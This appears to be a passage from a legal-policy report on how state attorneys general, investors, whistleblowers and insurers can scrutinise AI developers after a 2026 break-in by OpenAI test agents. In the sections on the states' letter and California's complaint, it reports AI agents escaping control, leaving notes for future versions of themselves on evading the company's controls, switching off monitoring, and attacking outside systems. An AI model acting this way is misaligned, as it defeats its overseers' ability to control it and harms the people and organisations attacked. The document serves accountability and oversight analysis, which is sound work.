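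### Why a state needs no injured person

The Ohio schoolteacher's suit fails in federal court because she has no injury of her own. An attorney general sues in the state's name to enforce the state's laws, usually in the state's courts, where the federal standing rule does not apply. A company can rarely move such a case to federal court on the ground that it is based in another state, because a state does not count as a citizen for that purpose.

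State officials usually sue under a deceptive-practices law, a state consumer law that lets them challenge misleading claims, often without proof of injury. Many states follow a test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer agency, set out in 1983, under which a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and could affect that consumer's decision about the product. When Iowa asks a court to stop a false claim, it does not have to prove that anyone relied on the claim or lost money, or that the company meant to deceive. If the company merely kept quiet about a fact, Iowa must also show that the company intended people to rely on the omission.

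| | Injured person's suit | State's deception suit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An actual injury | Usually a claim likely to mislead is enough |
| Causation | The product caused this person's injury | Not needed for a court order or penalties |
| Fault | Usually negligence or a defective product | Often none for a court order; some states require knowledge for penalties |
| Documents before suing | Almost never | Yes, by subpoena |
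| What the winner gets | Damages | A court order, penalties and sometimes refunds |

In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about its pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each misleading communication, and the state did not have to link any communication to a particular patient's injury.

The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. If a million Floridians saw a false claim, the maximum would be $10 billion if each viewing counted as a violation, but $10,000 if the claim counted once. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create new violations.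 None of these sums rises with the danger of the product, so a false claim about a harmless chatbot could cost as much as one about a model that can attack hospitals.

### Demanding documents before a lawsuit

An attorney general can also issue a civil subpoena, an official demand for documents, before filing suit. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. The agency's demand must be within its powers, reasonably specific and relevant. State courts generally apply similar tests. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, an attorney general can demand documents to find out whether anything happened.

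*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, makes 16 requests to OpenAI about the July break-in and the company's testing in general. They cover everything on the unreleased model involved and on any other occasion when an OpenAI model got into a computer system without permission. They also cover the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing, along with the related documents. A family suing over a suicide could probably obtain very little of this.

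Parts of Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI guard against tactics that slowed Minnesota's lawyers in the 1990s. Philip Morris had argued that it need not search its foreign affiliates' files, and Alabama defines OpenAI to include its parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. Tobacco lawyers had said they did not understand "smoking and health", and Alabama's subpoena includes three pages of definitions, with one for "and". If OpenAI withholds a document as privileged, it must log the author, the recipients and the reason. Minnesota used similar logs to argue that the cigarette makers had used their lawyers to hide research.

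A company that receives a subpoena can object, bargain over the scope or hand over very little, and the state then has to ask a judge to compel it to comply.

### From Florida's suit to eight more

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) starts with the company's marketing. Its first numbered paragraph consists of the words "Not so", with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page for parents. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten claims: four of deceptive or unfair practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. Among other things, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

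OpenAI answered that it had built protections for minors into its products, including parental controls and a tool that predicts a user's age, according to a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). A group of states also subpoenaed the company in June. CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that by late August, states had suits or investigations open over the company's handling of health data, its marketing to children and older people, and its models' tendency to flatter users.

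The break-in shifted the states' attention from the chatbot to the company's tests. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff who reported wrongdoing, and asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could do so "in a controlled and responsible way".

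A letter like this can't force a company to hand over records or stop what it is doing, but it makes destroying evidence much riskier. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to keep relevant records, and after such a letter it can hardly claim it didn't expect one. If it destroys them, a judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable, as Fitzpatrick did when American Tobacco refused to produce its research. OpenAI told reporters that it took the officials' questions seriously and would send them a technical report, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

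Alabama announced its subpoena three weeks later, as part of an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. They also say the danger from rogue agents was foreseeable. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of the states asked courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

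### Iowa's count on testing agents

Iowa was the only one of the eight to bring a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. It had begun preparing to sue before the break-in. In a request to hire outside lawyers, the Iowa Attorney General's Office described an investigation of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products, and said that no court had yet decided claims of this kind. The testing count is the closest any of the eight comes to a claim about catastrophic risk, but press coverage of the October suits concentrated on teenagers and gave it little attention.

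The eight suits are all based on consumer protection law, and Iowa's main consumer protection law is the Consumer Fraud Act. Bird used it in February to sue General Motors, which she accused of secretly collecting and selling drivers' data, according to Orrick's *Iowa attorney general files lawsuit against automaker* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Petition* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of Iowans bought cars without knowing that the cars were spying on them.

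A count based on OpenAI's testing would be harder to argue under the same law, because the Act covers conduct connected with selling or advertising something, and OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack. Iowa could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was on sale, and that people chose OpenAI's products partly because the company said it tested them carefully.

Iowa would then have to show either deception or unfairness. Deception means a tendency to mislead a substantial number of consumers about a material fact. An unfair practice causes consumers substantial, unavoidable injury that its benefits do not outweigh. The known victims of the break-in were companies and their customers, so Iowa would have trouble showing that the tests had already injured ordinary consumers in the state. The letter Bird led in August alleges an "imminent risk of substantial harm"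 to the states, but a risk may not satisfy a definition that requires a practice to cause injury. The federal consumer law also covers practices likely to cause injury. A deception claim looks stronger, because Iowa could win it without showing that an agent had harmed anybody in the state.

The eight suits share large identical passages, and all mainly ask for changes to ChatGPT and civil penalties. An order about testing would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because the company could not tell what the order required. An order to test agents "responsibly" could fail for the same reason. An order to cut off internet access or run particular monitoring software would be much easier to enforce.

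### What California's subpoenas produced

In August, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the break-in, and at the end of September he served another demand for documents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued about seven weeks later. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI had answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", consisting of its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

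The complaint did report one new fact, OpenAI's recent admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number alone does not show how serious those incidents were or what OpenAI counted as losing control. In October the company said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July break-in. Both statements could be true if most of the 80 incidents were minor. According to the complaint, later searches also found attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

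The complaint is one side's account, and some of it is open to question. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. But in the timeline that became public in August, OpenAI's staff traced the attack themselves after an internal alert.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and had dealt constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge can settle whether OpenAI dealt constructively with the office by looking at what the company handed over.

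Bonta wants OpenAI to change its testing practices and give up any profits it made from them. Unlike the four advocacy groups in San Francisco, the attorney general does not have to show a loss of money or property. If the case survives OpenAI's first challenges, the state can use ordinary discovery, which a judge can enforce.

### Which safety claims can a court test?

To win a deception case, a state has to prove that a statement was false or misleading, and many safety statements are too vague for that. Courts call such statements puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. The table sorts some of the claims at issue, and the entries in its last column are judgement calls.

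| What the states say OpenAI claimed | Evidence that could disprove it | How hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | Error rates, and an agreed rate that counts as reliable | Hard |
| ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing | Test records, and a standard of adequacy | Hard without a standard |
| OpenAI tests its models in secure environments under close monitoring | Records of the test set-up and of who was watching | Easier |
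| A larger share of computing power would go to safety research | Records of computer use, and of what managers intended when they promised it | Mixed |

The claim about monitoring is the most promising because a court could check it against OpenAI's records without deciding how safe an AI model should be. Those records would cover the July tests, which OpenAI ran without its reasoning monitor.

States can also partly avoid the need for a safety standard. FTC rules require a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim at the time it makes the claim, and California's attorney general can demand the evidence behind an advertising claim. The state would then have to show only that the company lacked good evidence for its safety claim, which is close to what Frances Kelsey had to find about thalidomide.

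A state can lose even when it has plenty of documents. New York's attorney general subpoenaed Exxon in 2015 and obtained millions of pages. In 2018 the state sued, alleging that the company had told investors it was planning for one cost of future climate rules but had often used a lower one. New York did not have to prove that Exxon meant to deceive anyone, but the judge ruled for Exxon in 2019 because the state had not shown that the company's statements would have misled a reasonable investor. The case was about how Exxon accounted for future costs, and the ruling did not address its responsibility for climate change.

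Deception law also gives companies a reason to say less. OpenAI's reports on its own failures are now evidence against it. In November Bonta quoted a disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring, and a research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A developer that had published neither would have been harder to sue. If companies did say less, officials could still test statements in the safety frameworks that the state AI laws require, even if those statements are vague.

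### Investors who relied on safety claims

Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements, and their injury is a fall in the share price. Under the main federal rule, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, and that they lost money when the truth came out. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Massey had published accident rates that made its mines look safer than the industry average, and a published rate is much easier to prove wrong than a promise to put safety first. Its shareholders later recovered $265 million.

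The Massey suit followed a disaster, but a company's share price can fall without one. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Google found no sign of misuse and did not disclose the flaw, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A newspaper revealed the flaw that October, the shares fell, and investors sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that a company may mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI developer that tells investors its agents could escape, when it knows that some already have, would face the same argument.

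AI companies have also faced securities claims, but the early ones mostly concerned exaggeration. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. The same year, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders over the company's claims about its driver-assistance software, but allowed them to try again.

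A share offering would make such suits easier to win. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in that document without proving that the company knew it was false. Florida filed its case weeks before OpenAI's planned offering, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Investors could compare any description of OpenAI's testing in a registration statement with what the states find.

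If a developer worth $1 trillion discloses a serious near miss and its shares fall by 5%, investors lose $50 billion even though no one was hurt. That is a much stronger incentive than a $1 million penalty under SB 53, but the money in a settlement comes largely from the company's current shareholders, who may include some of the people it misled. Investors who sue also generally can't demand documents until the judge decides whether their claim can proceed, because federal law has paused discovery until then since 1995. They have to start with leaks, news reports or documents that a state has already obtained.

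### Politics and secrecy

All 15 signatories of the August letter were Republicans, as were seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that this is a much narrower group than the 42 who took on Meta in 2023. But Bonta is a Democrat, which makes it harder to dismiss the cases as one party's campaign. OpenAI has a stronger complaint about being singled out, because Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their agents. The states can answer that the break-in by OpenAI's agents was far larger, but an official who wants headlines has good reason to choose the maker of the best-known chatbot.

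Courts can stop an investigation that punishes a critic. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order against Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, who had demanded records from the watchdog group Media Matters after it criticised the social network X. Paxton also signed the August letter to OpenAI. Exxon similarly argued that New York and Massachusetts had issued their climate subpoenas to punish it for its views, but a federal judge dismissed its suit in 2018 because the company had offered too little evidence of bad faith.

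The choice of lawyers also matters for disclosure. Iowa asked to pay its outside lawyers a contingent fee, a share of what they win. Such lawyers earn nothing extra for making a company's files public, but they do not always neglect disclosure. Minnesota's lawyers also worked for a contingent fee, and they insisted on a public archive.

Without a trial or a settlement like Minnesota's, subpoenaed documents can remain secret. California makes it a crime for officials to reveal what they learn from private documents obtained by subpoena, except in legal proceedings and a few other situations. The admission about more than 80 incidents became public because Bonta put it in a complaint. If he had settled before filing it, the figure might have stayed secret.

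### Could federal law override the states?

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI rules. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, moved to override them, and in December 2025 Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing the move. The FRONTIER Act would block many state rules written for AI developers but leave general consumer laws in place.

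Tobacco law suggests that deception claims would be the hardest for Congress to displace by accident. A federal law on cigarette packets barred states from imposing their own advertising rules on smoking and health. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine accused Philip Morris of deceiving them by advertising "light" cigarettes as less harmful. The Supreme Court voted five to four to let their suit proceed. The majority reasoned that Maine's law imposed a general duty not to deceive, which was not specific to smoking.

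A broad federal AI law would be more likely to block claims about how OpenAI runs its tests. If a judge ordered the company to keep agents off the internet, OpenAI could argue that the state had used a lawsuit to write a safety rule for AI. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), ruling that a patient could not use state injury law to demand a safer heart catheter design than the one federal regulators had approved. Iowa might therefore keep its claims about what OpenAI told consumers and lose its count about testing.

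## What insiders can reveal

By mid-November California's subpoenas to OpenAI had produced little beyond blog posts and redacted messages, and reporters had learned more without a subpoena. On 29 September The New York Times described emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of the reply, which was that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

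An insider can make such papers public without having been injured or getting a judge's permission. But one employee sees only part of a company, and may have to break a contract or the law to take papers out. Without papers, outsiders have to decide whether to believe the employee.

### Papers from a cigarette maker's law firm

Merrell Williams was a paralegal in Louisville, Kentucky, at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. From 1988 to 1992 he sorted the company's old files for use in smokers' lawsuits, and he secretly copied some of them. In the spring of 1994 the copies reached Congress, journalists and a tobacco researcher at the University of California. Mulderig puts the leak at about 8,000 pages in *Tobacco cases may be only the tip of the iceberg*. That is about six times the 1,350 pages Brown & Williamson had produced in lawsuits before 1994.

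The papers included a 1963 memo in which the company's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994, weeks before the memo became public, the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

Williams was easy to discredit. He had asked for money over his heart disease, a lawyer preparing Mississippi's suit against the industry later helped him buy a house, and Brown & Williamson accused him of theft. None of this weakened the memo, which had a date and an author. The company in effect conceded that the papers were real when it sued the university to get them back. It lost in 1995, and the university's library put the papers online.

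After the leak, it was still unclear whether a court could use the papers. Mulderig, who writes from the defence side, says Florida's lawyers challenged the industry's privilege over as many as 123 documents. A special master examined 13, ordered the release of eight under the crime-fraud exception and upheld privilege for the other five. So the leak probably exposed some genuine legal advice.

### Jeffrey Wigand's testimony

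Jeffrey Wigand ran research and development at Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. He testified in Mississippi in November 1995 that the chief executive had privately acknowledged that nicotine was addictive, and that a company lawyer had cut damaging passages from the minutes of a scientific meeting.

Much of this rested on Wigand's memory, so the company targeted him. It sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier on his private life. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal checked the dossier and found many of its accusations poorly supported. CBS held back an interview with him for months, partly for fear that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for inducing him to break the agreement. The company dropped its suit in 1997, during the industry's settlement talks with the states.

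The chief executive denied Wigand's account of their conversations, and no memo recorded them. People still had good reason to believe Wigand because Yeaman's memo, which was already public, supported his account. Without that document, he would have been much easier to dismiss.

### Three engineers leave General Electric

In February 1976, three years before the Three Mile Island accident, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California. They had worked on control rooms, safety systems and containments, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter, "We cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage."

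The engineers offered expert opinion but no secret documents. According to Time's *The San Jose Three*, they presented no new arguments. Minor said the fire at Browns Ferry had shaken his confidence in the safety systems, but that fire was public knowledge. General Electric said the men had never raised broad concerns with management. Some scientists suspected a political motive, because all three belonged to the same spiritual movement, the Creative Initiative Foundation, and were leaving to campaign for a ballot measure against new reactors.

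According to Nader's *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, they testified before Congress that month alongside an engineer who had just quit the NRC, at the invitation of Senator John Pastore, a leading supporter of nuclear power. Californians rejected the ballot measure in June by about two to one, but days earlier the state legislature had passed a milder law that blocked new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear companies from punishing workers who reported safety violations. The engineers were one of several influences on these changes.

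The accident at Three Mile Island supported their general claim, but it began with a stuck valve in another manufacturer's reactor, and nobody could have prevented it by reading the resignation letters. Bridenbaugh worried more specifically that one of General Electric's containment designs might not withstand the force of the steam released in an accident. The NRC already knew of this problem, and plant owners later reinforced the structures. In 2011, three reactors with that design melted down at Fukushima, Japan, mainly because a tsunami had cut off their power.

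### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. He expected this to cost him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. Departing staff also had to keep the agreement secret, so those who signed could not explain their silence.

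Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known that the company could take back people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the terms. In July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal officials. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

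The documents in this case were complete enough that nobody had to take Kokotajlo's word, and they changed what the company did. But they were about contracts and contained nothing about the danger of any model.

### Documents and opinions

Most insider warnings about AI have been statements of opinion. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a way to slow development of the most advanced systems.

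The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) noted that, unlike with earlier resignations, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Neither Coxon's posts nor the replies disclosed an unpublished test result.

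Three weeks later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the break-in, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said she had tried to have her old access to that inbox removed.

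Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the three fired employees denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. OpenAI told her it had found a pattern of violations but would not give details. It also told NPR that the violations went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as proof that companies can't supervise themselves, partly because they came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with outside evaluators. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, and the timing alone can't show why OpenAI acted.

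| Disclosure | What someone outside the company has read | What depends on trusting a person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | The agreements and related company papers | How much Altman knew |
| Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in | The emails, which reporters saw | That OpenAI added no new safeguards in response |
| Coxon's resignation | Nothing from inside the companies | That the companies put racing ahead of safety |
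| The October firings | A letter from the three and an internal OpenAI memo | The real reason for the firings |

The emails to OpenAI's executives are the closest parallel to the tobacco papers. They could matter in court because ignoring a warning makes a company look more reckless, and punitive damages usually require recklessness. Marcus expects them to be the first exhibit in any suit over the break-in. But as the newspaper described them, the emails were about poor monitoring and did not predict that agents would attack another company.

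Opinions can also end up in legal papers. In its November complaint, the California Attorney General's Office quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These quotes help show that OpenAI's staff saw a serious danger, but they give a judge no way to calculate how large it is.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in May 2026 that agents were getting onto the internet during tests, and had told a government agency. No statute says how a company must secure tests of AI models, so the engineer might have struggled to name a law the company had broken. California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect employees from being fired for reporting a danger unless they have reasonable cause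 to think it is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has long protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but that the laws protecting employees of private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also requires developers to publish safety frameworks, narrows this gap in two ways. It makes some broken promises illegal, such as ignoring a published framework, so any employee can report them under the general whistleblower law. It also protects some people who report a danger that breaks no law, subject to several conditions.

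SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that this could mean anyone with some responsibility for information security or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to try to make models misbehave. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the state could make up for much of the law's weakness by interpreting it generously.

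The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law's usual threshold applies, so the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and come from a single incident. That incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An engineer who reasonably expects a model to kill 40 people would not meet these conditions, nor would one who expects hundreds of separate deaths over several years.

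The employee may take the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague whose job is to investigate such problems. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. A person needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion may therefore have no claim under the catastrophic-risk clause if the company works out who sent the report.

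The rules of proof help an employee who sues over retaliation. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. The state's fine for retaliation is weaker, at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and one two-hundredth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

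Illinois has copied most of California's protections and will let covered employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law already covers dangers to the public, even a danger to one person. The European Union extended its whistleblower directive to the AI Act in August 2026. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

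| Law | Who is protected | Dangers they can report without a breach of law | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks only | Attorney general, federal authority, manager or responsible colleague |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks only | Much as in California |
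| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A manager or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer |
| European Union, whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, and relatives who might suffer reprisals at work | None, though acts that defeat a law's purpose count as breaches | The company or an authority; the public in some cases |
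| Proposed federal act | Employees; contractors too in the defence bill version | Any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Managers, regulators and members of Congress |

The federal proposal would remove California's 50-death threshold and cover the whole country. But the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on AI safety, would let any member of the public report an incident without including whistleblower protection, so an employee could be fired for making a report.

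SB 53 would have helped little in the cases that made news in 2026. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives chose recipients the law allows, but to be protected they would have had to connect poor monitoring with a risk of more than 50 deaths. Their conversations with a newspaper had no protection. Korbak's work with METR was part of his job, but SB 53 does not cover disclosures to METR, so he would need to show that OpenAI punished him for something he had told a manager or an official. Coxon had already resigned and went straight to the public.

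### A broken promise or an unacceptable risk?

An insider can often prove that a company broke a promise. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. In 2024 people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received close to that much. The company's usage records would show whether they were right. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the brief, they recalled managers telling them that nonprofit control was essential to the company's mission. OpenAI was planning to end that control at the time, but dropped the plan in May.

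Proving that a risk is unacceptable requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe and deciding how much of that risk the public should bear. A researcher may be well placed to judge how a model behaves, but has no special authority on how much danger the public should accept. Coxon's colleagues had read many of the same results, and most of them stayed.

Resignations are also a poor measure of what staff think. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 1% of them consider the risk intolerable. Fifty people could resign in protest, one a week for nearly a year, while 99% of their colleagues disagreed. Resignations can also understate concern, because people who fear the technology most may never take a job at the company, and those who stay own shares that would lose value if development stopped. An anonymous survey of all the staff, with the response rate published, would be better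 evidence than the resignations or the open letters.

The best evidence an insider could bring is the company's own figures. If an internal assessment found that a model had crossed a danger threshold in the company's published framework, and managers released it without the promised safeguards, the documents would show a broken promise and a risk that the company had called too high. No leak from an AI developer has yet shown this. Tobacco insiders had an easier task, because epidemiologists had already measured the danger and the leaked papers only had to show that the company knew.

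### Mistakes, secrets and reprisals

Insiders can be wrong even when their documents are real. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Google fired him, and most researchers thought the transcripts showed only that the model was good at producing humanlike text. Similarly, an engineer who sees one alarming test result may not know that another team has fixed the problem.

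A leak can also spread the danger it is meant to expose. Files proving that a model can help make a biological weapon may contain the instructions it gave, and a description of how AI agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack. This is a good reason to send reports to officials instead of publishing everything at once, since officials can check them privately and ask the company for its side.

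Officials then have to act on these reports. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear power to act on a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. If the attorney general takes no action, the employee can still go to a newspaper, but would lose SB 53's protection. The European directive does protect people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public.

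Retaliation can be hard to prove, whatever the law says. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch that she considered risky. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An engineer is suing Elon Musk's xAI in California, alleging that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Employers sometimes have to dismiss people for mishandling secrets, and some of those people will also have raised safety concerns.

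Colleagues who can't tell which explanation is true may decide to keep quiet. In their letter, the three people OpenAI fired in October wrote that current staff were "afraid to speak". An OpenAI research leader replied in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. California's attorney general must publish the first yearly summary of employees' reports under SB 53, without names, on 1 January 2027. As with the summary of incidents, a low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that employees had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.

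## What insurers' prices and refusals show

An insurer can ask to see the kind of internal files that employees can lose their jobs for showing to outsiders, and it loses money if it misjudges the danger of covering a company. Insurers have occasionally acted on a hazard long before the courts did. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned asbestos workers away because they assumed the work was unhealthy. Workers did not win a major suit against asbestos manufacturers until the early 1970s.

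The life insurers could judge the risk from workers who were sick, but anyone insuring an AI developer against a catastrophe has to price something that has never happened.

### How an insurer sets a price

An insurer starts from the pure premium, the amount it expects to pay out in an average year:

pure premium = yearly chance of a claim × size of the claim

To set a premium, an insurer estimates the chance and size of a loss, then adds its running costs, a profit and a margin in case the estimate is too low. Anyone who knows the price and can guess the additions can work back to the insurer's estimate, so a premium could act as a public estimate of risk before any harm occurs. It should also be more careful than an estimate given in an interview, because an insurer that charges too little pays for the mistake.

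Wimbledon reportedly paid about $2 million a year for pandemic insurance and collected about $141 million after cancelling the 2020 tournament. The premium was 1.4% of the payout, so the insurers probably put the yearly chance of such a claim below one in 70. That was a sensible figure for a kind of disruption last seen in 1918. But the press reported the numbers only after the pandemic had begun.

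For $1 billion of cover against an AI catastrophe, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 gives a pure premium of $100,000, and a chance of 1 in 100 gives $10 million. Loss data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. An underwriter (the person who decides what to insure and at what price) who thinks the two equally likely would set the pure premium at the average, about $5 million. If a colleague then argues for 1 in 10 and the underwriter gives that view a weight of 10%, the pure premium nearly triples to about $14.5 million. Nobody has learned anything new about AI models, so the price mostly reflects how little is known about the risk.

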